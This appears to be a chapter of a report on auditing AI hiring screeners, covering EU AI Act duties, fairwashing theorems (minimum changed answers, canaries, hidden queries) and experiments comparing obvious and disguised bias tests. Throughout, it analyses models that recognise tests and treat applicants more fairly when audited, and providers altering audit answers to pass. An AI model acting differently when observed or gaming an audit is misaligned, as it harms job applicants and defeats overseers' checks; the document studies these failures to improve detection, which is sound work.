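### Updates, retraining and edited prompts

An assessment under internal control has no expiry date. A certificate from a notified body lasts at most four years for systems in Annex III, but internal control produces no certificate. The provider needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification. This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the European Commission, says that a change of operating system or software architecture may affect compliance.

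If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. Suppose a provider documents that its screener will retrain every month on recruiters' decisions and that the impact ratio will stay above 0.9. In the sixth month, the ratio drops to 0.70 for real applicants but is still 0.98 on the provider's paired test résumés. The provider did not plan for that drop, so it should carry out a new assessment. But if it checks every version only with the same paired résumés, it will conclude that the retraining went as planned.

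A vendor that replaces the language model inside its screener without having planned to would probably need a new assessment, unlike in New York, where changing a tool doesn't trigger a new audit. A vendor that described future model upgrades in its first assessment could argue that it had planned the change.

An employer can also trigger an assessment, because using a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants may make it the provider of a new high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's report, warns that this can also create work for the original provider and calls for clearer limits. The original provider must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. If the original provider knows that its model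 behaves differently in tests, it would arguably have to disclose this as a known limitation.

A smaller edit, such as adding a sentence to the prompt of a tool that the vendor already sells as a screener, is harder to classify. It could count as a substantial modification if it affects compliance, but an employer has little way of knowing whether it does without retesting the tool.

### Monitoring after sale

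High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A model has no information in advance about which logged decisions someone will examine, so logs from ordinary use are well suited to comparing its behavior in tests with its real decisions. A log that held scores but no résumés, prompts or model versions would be of little use for this comparison. The Act lists details that logs must include for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for employment systems. It requires only that those systems can record events relevant to spotting risks, detecting substantial modifications and monitoring their operation.

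Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that actively and systematically collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the AI system still complies. The provider designs its own monitoring plan. The Act originally required the Commission to set out a template and a list of required elements for the plan in a binding implementing act. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027.

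Employers too must monitor the system, based on the provider's instructions for use. These instructions must state the accuracy levels from the provider's tests and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. A diligent employer could compare those figures with its own. An employer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to fundamental rights must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and stop using the system.

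The Act also requires the employer to assign people to oversee the system, and the provider to make it possible for them to notice anomalies. A recruiter who reviews one application at a time is unlikely to notice that a screener favours one group, since each rejection may look reasonable. The employer has to examine the decisions in bulk to see the pattern, but the Act doesn't say how often or which groups to compare.

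A breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, and illegal discrimination would normally qualify. The provider must report it within 15 days of learning of it, so someone has to discover the discrimination first. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, which could preserve a learned difference that retraining might erase.

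### What authorities can examine

A market surveillance authority can obtain a system's documentation and the data that the provider used to train and test it. The authority could search the test data for features that real applications lack and build a new test without them. If documents and tests are insufficient, it can also demand the source code. The code could reveal a rule that someone wrote to detect an auditor's account, but not a difference that a language model learned in training, because such differences are stored in the model's parameters. The Act mentions access to parameters in its provisions on notified bodies, but not in those on market surveillance.

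Many vendors build their screeners on another company's model. If an authority can't complete an investigation because it lacks information about that model, it can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to obtain the information. When the same company developed both the model and the hiring tool, the Omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising the provider. The AI Office can order access to the system and explanations of how it works, and can appoint outside experts. It takes over conformity assessment only for systems that already require an outside assessor, which these hiring tools don't.

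Equality bodies and similar organisations may also ask authorities to organise a test if the documents don't settle whether a system has broken anti-discrimination law. A model might recognise these tests too, and the vendor may know about them. When the AI Office inspects a provider, it has to explain the subject and purpose of its investigation.

Authorities can sometimes test a system without the vendor knowing. The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 lets them acquire products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely. An authority could pose as a small employer, subscribe to a screening tool and submit invented job applications. The vendor would have no reason to treat the account differently. The model might still recognise the applications as invented, so the authority would have to write them carefully.

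### Whether anyone has to compare tests with use

The Act requires a test before sale, and its requirements continue afterwards. It describes risk management as "a continuous iterative process" and requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must evaluate compliance for as long as the system is in use, and must correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies. These duties apply whatever the cause of a problem, so a regulator could act on the invented screener's treatment of real applicants without showing that the screener recognised its tests. A provider with the logs and the original test results would have much of what it needs to find a difference between the screener's behaviour in tests and in use.

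No provision requires the provider to calculate the same metric on test data and on real decisions and explain any difference. A provider could monitor complaints, crashes and overall accuracy, find nothing wrong, and never calculate selection rates by group. The word "consistently" in Article 9 doesn't help much, because the provider demonstrates consistency through its own tests and decides what to measure, even though it has the most to lose from a bad result.

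Comparing the rates wouldn't show the cause, since real applicants may differ from invented ones. To find the cause, the provider could rerun the real applications from the logs through its test set-up. If the ratio rises to nearly 0.98, something about the set-up changes how the screener behaves. If it stays at 0.70, the difference lies in the applications, and the provider would then have to find out whether the screener responds to the applicants' backgrounds or to signs that a résumé is invented. The Act permits this experiment but doesn't require it.

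On balance, the Act enables careful providers to detect an adaptive manager but gives careless ones little reason to try. Complaints or an investigation might still reveal a large, persistent difference. A modest one could easily go unnoticed, particularly if it is between ethnic groups, because employers may lack data on ethnicity.

### Standards, the Code of Practice and platform work

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could close this gap. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A standard on testing could require providers to rerun logged applications or to check whether a model can tell test data from real data. Test recognition does not appear in the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or in its annexes on conformity assessment. The closest provision is a list of security threats in Article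 15, such as tampering with training data, but these concern attacks by outsiders.

The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on how to comply will follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The draft guidelines are therefore not where such a requirement would appear either.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, does address the problem. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and developers that sign up to it commit to evaluation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. These evaluations concern large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A vendor might therefore build a screener on a model whose developer has checked for hidden dangerous abilities, without anyone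 testing whether it treats job applicants more fairly in tests than in real use.

The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 EU law on companies such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, requires platforms to evaluate how individual decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Platforms must do this at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use. Because the evaluation concerns decisions about real workers, it needn't involve any test that a model could recognise. However, platforms evaluate themselves, and the directive doesn't cover ordinary employers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so most platforms have probably yet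 to carry out their first evaluation.

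## Mathematical results on audits that can be answered selectively

New York's test-data audits and the EU's tests before sale judge a system by its answers to prepared questions. A provider that knows which answers will be judged can change a few of them without changing the underlying system. Researchers call this fairwashing, and they have calculated how few changes it takes and what an auditor would need to detect them. Most of their theorems concern a dishonest company, so they apply only in part to a model that recognises tests by itself.

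### How few answers a provider has to change

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees a system's answers to queries but not its internal workings. Suppose the queries, called the audit set, are *n*₁ job applications from one group and *n*₀ from another, and the system selects or rejects each applicant. The auditor calculates the two groups' selection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₀, and the gap between them, *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₀. The system passes if the gap is no larger than a threshold ε in either direction.

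Now suppose that the honest answers would give a gap above the threshold, and the provider alters some of them before the auditor sees them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove a lower limit on the number of changes, *m*. The proof has three steps:

1. Each changed answer affects only one group's selection rate. It moves *p*₁ by 1/*n*₁ or *p*₀ by 1/*n*₀.
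2. A change has more effect in the smaller group. If that group has *n*_min members, one change can reduce the gap by at most 1/*n*_min, and *m* changes can reduce it by at most *m*/*n*_min.
3. To pass, the provider must reduce the gap by at least *d* − ε. So *m*/*n*_min must be at least *d* − ε.

Multiplying both sides by *n*_min gives

*m* ≥ (*d* − ε) × *n*_min

rounded up to a whole number. A provider can normally achieve this minimum by making every change in the smaller group.

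In Godinot and colleagues' example, the audit set has 400 queries, half from each group, and the gap exceeds the threshold by 0.01. The provider must change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If the smaller group made up 40 of the 400 queries, one change would be enough. An excess of 0.10 would take 20 changes in the balanced set and four in the unbalanced one. An auditor who includes few minority applicants therefore makes cheating easier.

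New York's bias audits use the impact ratio, which divides the selection rates instead of subtracting them, but similar arithmetic applies. Suppose a test-data audit has the same numbers of applicants as the city's example, and the screener again selects 412 of the 797 White applicants, a rate of 0.517. If it really selects only 140 of the 390 Black applicants, a rate of 0.359, the impact ratio is 0.359 ÷ 0.517, or 0.69.

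For a ratio of 0.80, the Black selection rate has to reach 0.80 × 0.517, or about 0.414. That is 161.3 of the 390 Black applicants, so the provider must report 162 selections instead of 140. Changing these 22 answers, fewer than 2% of the total, raises the ratio from 0.69 to just above 0.80. The provider could instead report more rejections of White applicants, but that would take 55 changes. The audit also reports separate ratios for Black men and Black women, so the provider might have to choose its 22 answers carefully or change a few more.

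Employers usually reject most applicants, so this manipulation requires even fewer changed answers. If the screener selected 41 of the White applicants and 14 of the Black applicants, the ratio would be about 0.70, and changing three answers would raise it above 0.80.

In an audit of logged decisions, the provider answers no queries, but a company may be able to choose which records the auditor sees. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) simulated a company that gives the auditor a flattering sample of its data. In the simulation, a supervisory authority holds the full data and uses seven statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative. The company knows the tests and keeps drawing samples until it finds the best one that passes them all.

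The results depended heavily on the data. In one set of income data, the true impact ratio was 0.67. By choosing 10% of the records, the company could report a ratio of 0.95 without failing a test. With 20% of the records, the highest ratio it could report was 0.84. In data on public health coverage, it could raise a ratio of 0.32 only to 0.35 with the smaller sample and not at all with the larger one. The largest increases were in data on bank fraud, where only about 1% of cases had a positive outcome. The company could raise a ratio of 0.35 to 1.00 with the smaller sample and to 0.80 with the larger. Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples that the company doesn't choose. New York's rule includes no authority that compares an auditor's records with the full set.

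### Why one source of answers is not enough

In the example with 22 changed answers, the auditor receives 162 selections among the Black applicants and 412 among the White applicants. An honest screener could have produced exactly the same answers, so no statistical test can distinguish the two cases. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the provider sees the new questions too and adjusts its answers.

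*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, states the general result that if the provider controls the auditor's only source of answers, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. This assumes that the auditor knows nothing else. A real auditor would probably notice if a screening algorithm selected an applicant without a medical degree for a surgeon's job.

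The simplest way to add outside knowledge is to include some queries whose honest answers the auditor already knows. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. An auditor might, for example, have submitted the same application earlier through the employer's ordinary careers page. If the provider changes the answer to a canary, the auditor catches it. With *k* canaries among *n* queries, of which the provider changes *m*, the probability of catching at least one change is

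1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

Here *q* is the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary from an ordinary query. A provider that recognises a canary will answer it honestly.

In an audit with 400 queries and 20 perfectly hidden canaries (*q* = 1), the auditor has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of catching a provider that changes two answers. The chance rises to about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the provider changes 40 answers, which hides an excess gap of 0.20 in a balanced audit set. Canaries are therefore much more likely to expose large lies than small ones.

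Adding canaries soon becomes impractical. The formula treats each canary as an independent draw, but by an exact count, an auditor would need 311 canaries among the 400 queries for a 95% chance of catching two changes. An auditor who already knew 311 honest answers would have little need for the other 89. In the example with 22 changes among 1,187 answers, 20 canaries give about a 31% chance of detection, and 100 give about 85%.

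### Prior knowledge and second sources

An auditor who doesn't know the system's honest answers may still know what reasonable answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor with a private set of correctly labeled cases. In hiring, these could be résumés that experienced recruiters have rated. The auditor checks whether the system's answers are fair and whether they are close enough to the labels. A provider that changes many answers to pass the fairness check may fail the check against the labels.

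The auditor has to keep the labels secret. A provider that knows them can find a set of answers that is both fair and close to the labels, unless the labels rule out a fair system altogether. Recruiters' ratings from a published benchmark would therefore be of little use.

Even secret labels fail to expose manipulation if they are perfectly fair. The provider's changes then tend to move its answers towards the labels, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the probability of detection is zero under their assumptions. This is a problem for hiring audits because a conscientious auditor would want labels that favour neither group, but a screener that cheats by selecting the groups equally would match those labels better than an honest, biased one.

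The method also needs a task on which honest systems rarely disagree with the labels. In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, honest models differed from the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, and a provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Raising the number of queries to as many as 5,000 nearly eliminated the gap a provider could hide in only one task, judging whether a person was smiling. Recruiters agree less about who deserves an interview than about who is smiling, so the 22 changes in the bias audit above, which affect under 2% of the answers, would be easy to mistake for ordinary disagreements.

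An auditor with a second source of answers does not need to know which answers are right. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the answers a platform gives through its official audit channel with those it gives ordinary users. A regulator could submit applications through a vendor's audit account and compare the results with those of similar applications submitted through an employer's careers page.

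The two sources rarely match perfectly. For instance, the audit channel might have a field for sex while the careers page accepts only a résumé, so the auditor has to infer sex from first names. The paper's name-based method is right 94.2% of the time on French names, so even an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor accuses the platform only if there are more mismatches than such errors can plausibly explain.

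In a simulation with census data, the platform's model had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women. The platform passed the fairness check by turning about 32% of the model's negative decisions on women into positive ones. The auditor detected this 70% of the time by using 127 of its 750 queries for comparison. Detection depends on the platform not recognising the auditor in the second source and not supplying the estimate of how often innocent mismatches occur. A platform that supplies the estimate can exaggerate the error rate until its manipulation looks like noise.

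### Consistency rules and hidden queries

Another kind of dishonest provider answers the audit truthfully and replaces the model afterwards. The auditor can respond by repeating the queries later and penalising any changed answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examine how effective this rule is. The replacement must agree with the original on every audited query but can differ anywhere else.

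For a model flexible enough to give any pattern of answers, the rule achieves very little. Its answer to one application then implies nothing about its answer to the next, and no clever choice of queries restricts the replacement more than a random sample would. If the auditor checks a share *s*₁ of one group and *s*₀ of the other, two models that both pass the consistency check can have gaps that differ by as much as

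2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀)

The gap can range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 2. Checking 10% of each group reduces that only to 1.8. In experiments on tabular data, linear models allowed a much smaller difference than tree-based ones when the dataset was large. The 2024 paper didn't test language models, which are more flexible than any model it did test.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a provider can introduce after passing. Let *N* be the number of people whose decisions the provider could reverse to widen the gap, which means rejected members of the favoured group and selected members of the other. If the auditor can check *B* people and the larger group has *s*_max members, the gap can grow by at least

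(*N* − *B*) ÷ *s*_max

Suppose a certified screener selects half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. *N* is then 1,000, the 500 rejected men plus the 500 selected women. If the auditor checks 200 people, the gap in selection rates can grow by (1,000 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 0.80, even if the auditor chooses the best possible 200. The provider could then select 90% of men and 10% of women without contradicting any audited answer. Providers are unlikely to do this, because few employers would want such a screener. Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary classifiers produced smaller increases.

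The 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues instead prevents the provider from learning which answers count. The provider and auditor first agree on a large set of applications. The provider records an answer to each one and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which makes later changes detectable. The auditor then picks a random subset to audit and collects only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.

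Roughly speaking, the auditor encrypts a list with a 1 at the position of the wanted answer and 0 everywhere else. The provider's computer combines the encrypted list with its whole table of answers and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. Because the computer processes the entire table each time, the provider learns nothing about which answer the auditor took. Retrieving one answer from a small table takes about a millisecond.

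The provider now has to make the whole candidate set look fair. If the auditor draws the 400 balanced queries in the earlier case from 2,000 balanced candidates, and the excess gap is still 0.01, reducing the gap to the threshold takes at least ten changes instead of two. Even then the provider would pass only about half the time, because a random audit set can easily have a larger gap than the candidate set it comes from. The paper's main theorem shows that about 220 changes are enough here to pass with 95% probability, as long as the threshold is high enough to leave room for them. This isn't the minimum, and if the screener selects about half of each group, a normal approximation suggests that around 80 would be enough.

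With 20 hidden canaries, the detection probability rises from 10% when two of 400 answers are changed to about 56% when 80 of 2,000 are changed. In the paper's experiments, the provider tried to hide half of its model's gap and the auditor had 50 canaries. On criminal-risk data with race as the protected attribute, hiding the queries raised the detection probability from 68% to 90%. On hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates and the gap was tiny, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

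### When the model itself recognises the test

In these theorems, the provider receives the whole audit set, calculates the gap its honest answers would show, and changes just enough answers to pass. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) describe this as a worst case, since auditors usually send their queries one at a time. A language model that judges each résumé in a separate request has no record of how many applicants it has already selected, so it cannot pick the 22 answers that would lift a ratio just above 0.80, though an agent with memory might be able to.

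But a model can pass without counting anything if it has learned to treat the groups alike whenever a résumé looks like part of a test. The invented résumé screener, for example, selected 50 of the 100 test applicants in one group and 49 of the 100 in the other. Suppose it would have selected only 35 of the second group if it had classified them as real applicants. It then changed 14 answers, although a provider that calculated the minimum could have changed only five and had a ratio of 0.80. The minimum-change bound is simple arithmetic and holds for any set of answers, but a model that follows such a rule will often change more answers than the minimum.

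The model should be easier to catch because it changes more answers. With 20 perfect canaries among the 200 applications, the detection probability is about 77% for 14 changes, compared with 40% for five. However, the auditor has to know how the screener would have treated those 20 applicants in ordinary use. If the auditor obtained the supposedly honest answers with another recognisable test, those answers will match the audit answers and the canaries will detect nothing, so *q* in the formula is effectively zero.

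Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models of roughly this kind. A hidden variable inside the model determines, separately for each input, whether it behaves safely or unsafely. Let *t* be the share of test inputs that trigger the unsafe behaviour, *u* the share of real inputs that do, and *L* the difference in average harm between the two behaviours. An auditor who sends *m* random test queries has to estimate the harm in real use without knowing whether the model is safe or unsafe. In the worse of these two cases, the estimate will on average be wrong by at least

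(*u* × *L* ÷ 4) × (1 − *t*)^*m*

If the model recognises every test, *t* is zero and the second factor stays at 1 however many queries the auditor sends. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects an extra 15% of real applicants from one group, so that *u* = 1 and *L* = 0.15. The estimate is then off by at least 0.0375. The actual error is 0.075, because an auditor who cannot tell 0 from 0.15 can do no better than guess the midpoint.

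If the model mistakes some tests for real applications, a large audit can help. If it makes this mistake once in 1,000 queries, the auditor needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance that the model treats at least one as real. In Srivastava's framework, the safe and unsafe behaviours look completely different, so one answer to such a query would expose the model. A hiring auditor would need many more such answers, since one rejected applicant doesn't establish bias.

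Srivastava also considers an auditor who uses a probe, a classifier that predicts which behaviour is active from the model's internal activity. The result requires samples from both tests and real use. With a probe that is right 90% of the time in each case, about 61,700 samples of each kind are enough to estimate the harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But an auditor with that many real decisions could calculate the selection rates directly from them. The probe would be more useful for finding out why these rates differed from the test rates.

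Most of the remedies against dishonest providers work less well against a model that recognises tests. Comparing the model's answers with recruiters' labels would raise no suspicion if the model treats test applicants as a fair recruiter would. A consistency rule also fails, because the model can give the same résumé the same answer every time the auditor submits it. The auditor would have to submit two versions of a résumé that differ only in the feature that marks a test, which requires some idea of what that feature is.

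Comparing two sources still works if one of them consists of real decisions. It may also work with invented applications if the model can't distinguish them from real ones. It doesn't work if the auditor sends the same tidy, matched résumés through both the audit account and the careers page. The vendor may not know that the second batch comes from an auditor, but the model can recognise the résumés in either channel, so the two sets of answers will agree.

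Hiding the auditor's queries does not stop the model from treating the audit as a test if every application in the candidate set looks like one. Private information retrieval conceals which 400 of the 2,000 answers the auditor will use, but the model treats all 2,000 as test material. Having to change extra answers would burden a provider that manipulates them strategically, but not the model, which applies the same rule to each résumé. If the candidates are instead real past applications in the employer's usual format, the model has little by which to recognise a test. Private information retrieval is still useful in that case, because the provider knows that the candidate set is for an audit and could edit the answers itself.

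Real job applications are hard to collect in large numbers, partly because of privacy law. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that several auditors each query a language model with their own private data. Each auditor shares only four numbers: how many people from each group they asked about and how many of each received a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups as one large audit. A group of employers could test a shared screener this way without exchanging résumés.

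The method is vulnerable to participants that invent their counts. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a model with a gap of 0.23 pass as fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore limit how many queries each auditor can report per round and give less weight to any auditor whose reports don't fit its earlier ones. With this defence, no clearly unfair model passed in their experiments, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest.

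The method assumes that the platform cannot distinguish the auditors' queries from those of ordinary users. This is plausible when employers resubmit their own past applications through their usual software, but much less plausible when the queries are synthetic résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

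## Experiments on hiring decisions under obvious and disguised tests

If a hiring model recognises matched résumés as a test and responds differently, an audit can miss discrimination even when nobody at the vendor cheats. Several experiments support the claim that models that look fair in simple tests can treat groups differently in more realistic ones, but none shows that a model hid discrimination because it recognised a test.

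### Matched applications

Most of these experiments adapt the correspondence study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. Here a language model takes the employer's place. Because the qualifications are the same, any systematic difference in treatment must be a response to the name. (Names also hint at social class, so it may not be a response to race alone.)

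Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. One application in each pair had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model reached the same decision on both applicants in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

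(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

If names made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs would go each way, and chance would rarely move either count by more than 40. The gap is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues showed the model one application at a time. Other researchers put several matched applications in one prompt, which makes the test obvious.

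### Realistic details and anti-bias instructions

A vendor can try to reduce bias by telling the model in the prompt not to discriminate, and earlier studies had found that this worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still works when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write.

The experiments used 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and varied the name and pronouns. They tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles, and averaged the results. The main models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models with downloadable weights. In simple prompts, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

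The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the race gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps persisted after the researchers deleted the passages in praise of diversity from Meta's description.

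Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the race gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Across the study, average gaps reached 12 points.

Race and gender never appeared in the written reasoning, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity. In one case, the model assessed the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times it noted long experience, a military background and a format that could be more polished. It recommended interviewing Williams, citing transferable skills, and rejected Baker, citing mostly governmental experience and an outdated format. A recruiter who read either assessment alone would have no reason to suspect bias.

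Part of the increase may arise because models are more selective under the realistic prompts. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. When nearly everyone is accepted, a slight preference changes few decisions because few applicants are close to the cut-off. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve and a favoured name adds a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap in acceptance rates is about 2 percentage points if 95% of the other group are accepted, and about 8 if 40% are.

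Karvonen and Marks did not separate this effect from a change in how much weight the models gave to names, but the distinction makes no difference to rejected applicants. If the 11-point gap is centered on Mistral's 40% acceptance rate, about 45% of Black and 34% of White candidates get an interview, an impact ratio of 0.76. Auditors should therefore test a screener at the selection rate the employer uses.

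### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender from the model's internal processing. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each of its layers. The researchers changed these numbers as follows:

1. They ran short synthetic decision scenarios through the model, some about Black people and some about White people, and averaged the activations for each group.
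2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1. The result is a direction, *u*, along which the groups differ.
3. They calculated each group's average position along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activation, *v*, to the midpoint along that direction and left the rest unchanged:

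*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

For example, if the group averages lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2, so activations at 3.4 and 0.7 both move to 2. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits to every word or word fragment at every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The researchers also tested résumés without names or other identifying details, to which they added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The edit nearly eliminated this preference, which deleting names would not have prevented.

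The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. In the realistic setting, it also raised one model's acceptance rate from 54% to 67%. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such changes, cannot fully explain this 13-point rise. Closing even a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more of the disfavoured group would raise the average acceptance rate by only six points. An employer would need to recalibrate the screener after the edit.

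Applying the edit requires the ability to change a model's internal calculations, so the researchers tested it only on the four open-weight models. A vendor that rents a model over the internet would need the developer's help. For an adaptive manager, the edit may be more attractive than an instruction in the prompt because it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction to ignore the applicant's race. If the edit removes the relevant information from every request, recognising a test should matter less, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

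### Wording that resembles a bias test

The experiment with company details didn't measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested. Gao and Kreiss (2025) came closer in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* by varying how much a prompt resembled a typical bias test, though they studied pronouns rather than hiring. They gave six open-weight models descriptions of people with attributes such as long hair or a moustache and calculated how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they".

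The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and whether they were questions or unfinished sentences. The shift between two versions is half the sum of the changes in the three pronouns' probabilities, ignoring signs. If "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "they" rises from 20% to 50% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.30. The score ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

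Most models averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than posing a question, though not for Llama 3.1 8B. The changes generally made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. Rewording two published bias benchmarks to make gender more prominent also shifted the measured bias, and sometimes reversed it.

These results could mean that models behave better when they recognise a bias test, but Gao and Kreiss think a simpler explanation is enough. Texts that discuss gender explicitly probably use "they" more often than other texts, and a model trained to predict text will reproduce that difference without representing the prompt as a test. The comparison is also flawed because asking for the first "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind is a different question from asking for the first word, so some change in the answer is to be expected.

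Auditors face the same problem under either explanation, because a model that answers questions about gender fairly may not be fair when a prompt never mentions it. But the remedies might differ, since concealing the audit's purpose would help little if the model is responding to ordinary wording that also appears in employers' prompts.

### Comparing people without an obvious match

Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* asked models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with medical bills, rent or education. In the transparent race prompts, four people made the same appeal under names associated with different races. In the disguised prompts, each person had a different story. The difficulty with disguise is that a person might receive more money because of a sadder story or an earlier place in the list. Lukk dealt with this by rotating the names, stories and positions across sets of four prompts:

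| | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| Prompt 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| Prompt 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| Prompt 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

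Each group appears once with every story and once in every place, so the effects of story and place average out over the set. No prompt contains two matching applicants.

Across 14 models, the average race gap was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones, while the gender gap rose from $25 to $102. These gaps are small compared with the $2,500 each of the four people would receive in an equal split. The models' approach changed much more. The median model gave everyone the same amount in every transparent race prompt, but in only 2% of disguised ones. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the transparent race prompts.

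Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the audit and responded in a socially desirable way. The benchmark included no questions about this, and Lukk acknowledges that the prompts may instead have resembled bias tests in the training data, or that the models may have treated identical claims identically because that is the right thing to do. Lukk argues that the response is specific to race and gender, because models almost never split the money equally when the appeals differed in what had caused the person's hardship. But the cause of someone's hardship, unlike a name, may seem relevant to how much help they deserve. A better comparison would vary another detail that is as irrelevant as a name.

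Statistical noise is another reason to expect larger gaps in the disguised prompts. The $36 and $121 figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favours. Even if a model ignores race, its estimated gap over a limited number of prompts will fall slightly above or below zero, and dropping the sign makes both errors count as bias. Without any bias, the average absolute gap will be about 0.8 times the standard error of the estimate, so a standard error of $150 would produce an average of $120. Equal splitting removes this noise from the transparent prompts, but *FairFund-Bench* has no placebo prompts for measuring how much remains in the disguised ones.

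Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe a similar mistake in their earlier draft. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two repeated runs, and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. They then proved that six groups with no real differences would give a ratio of about 2.25, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers.

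### Hobbies and placebo applicants

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran added the controls that the aid experiment lacked and moved the test to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with downloadable weights (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). For each field, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

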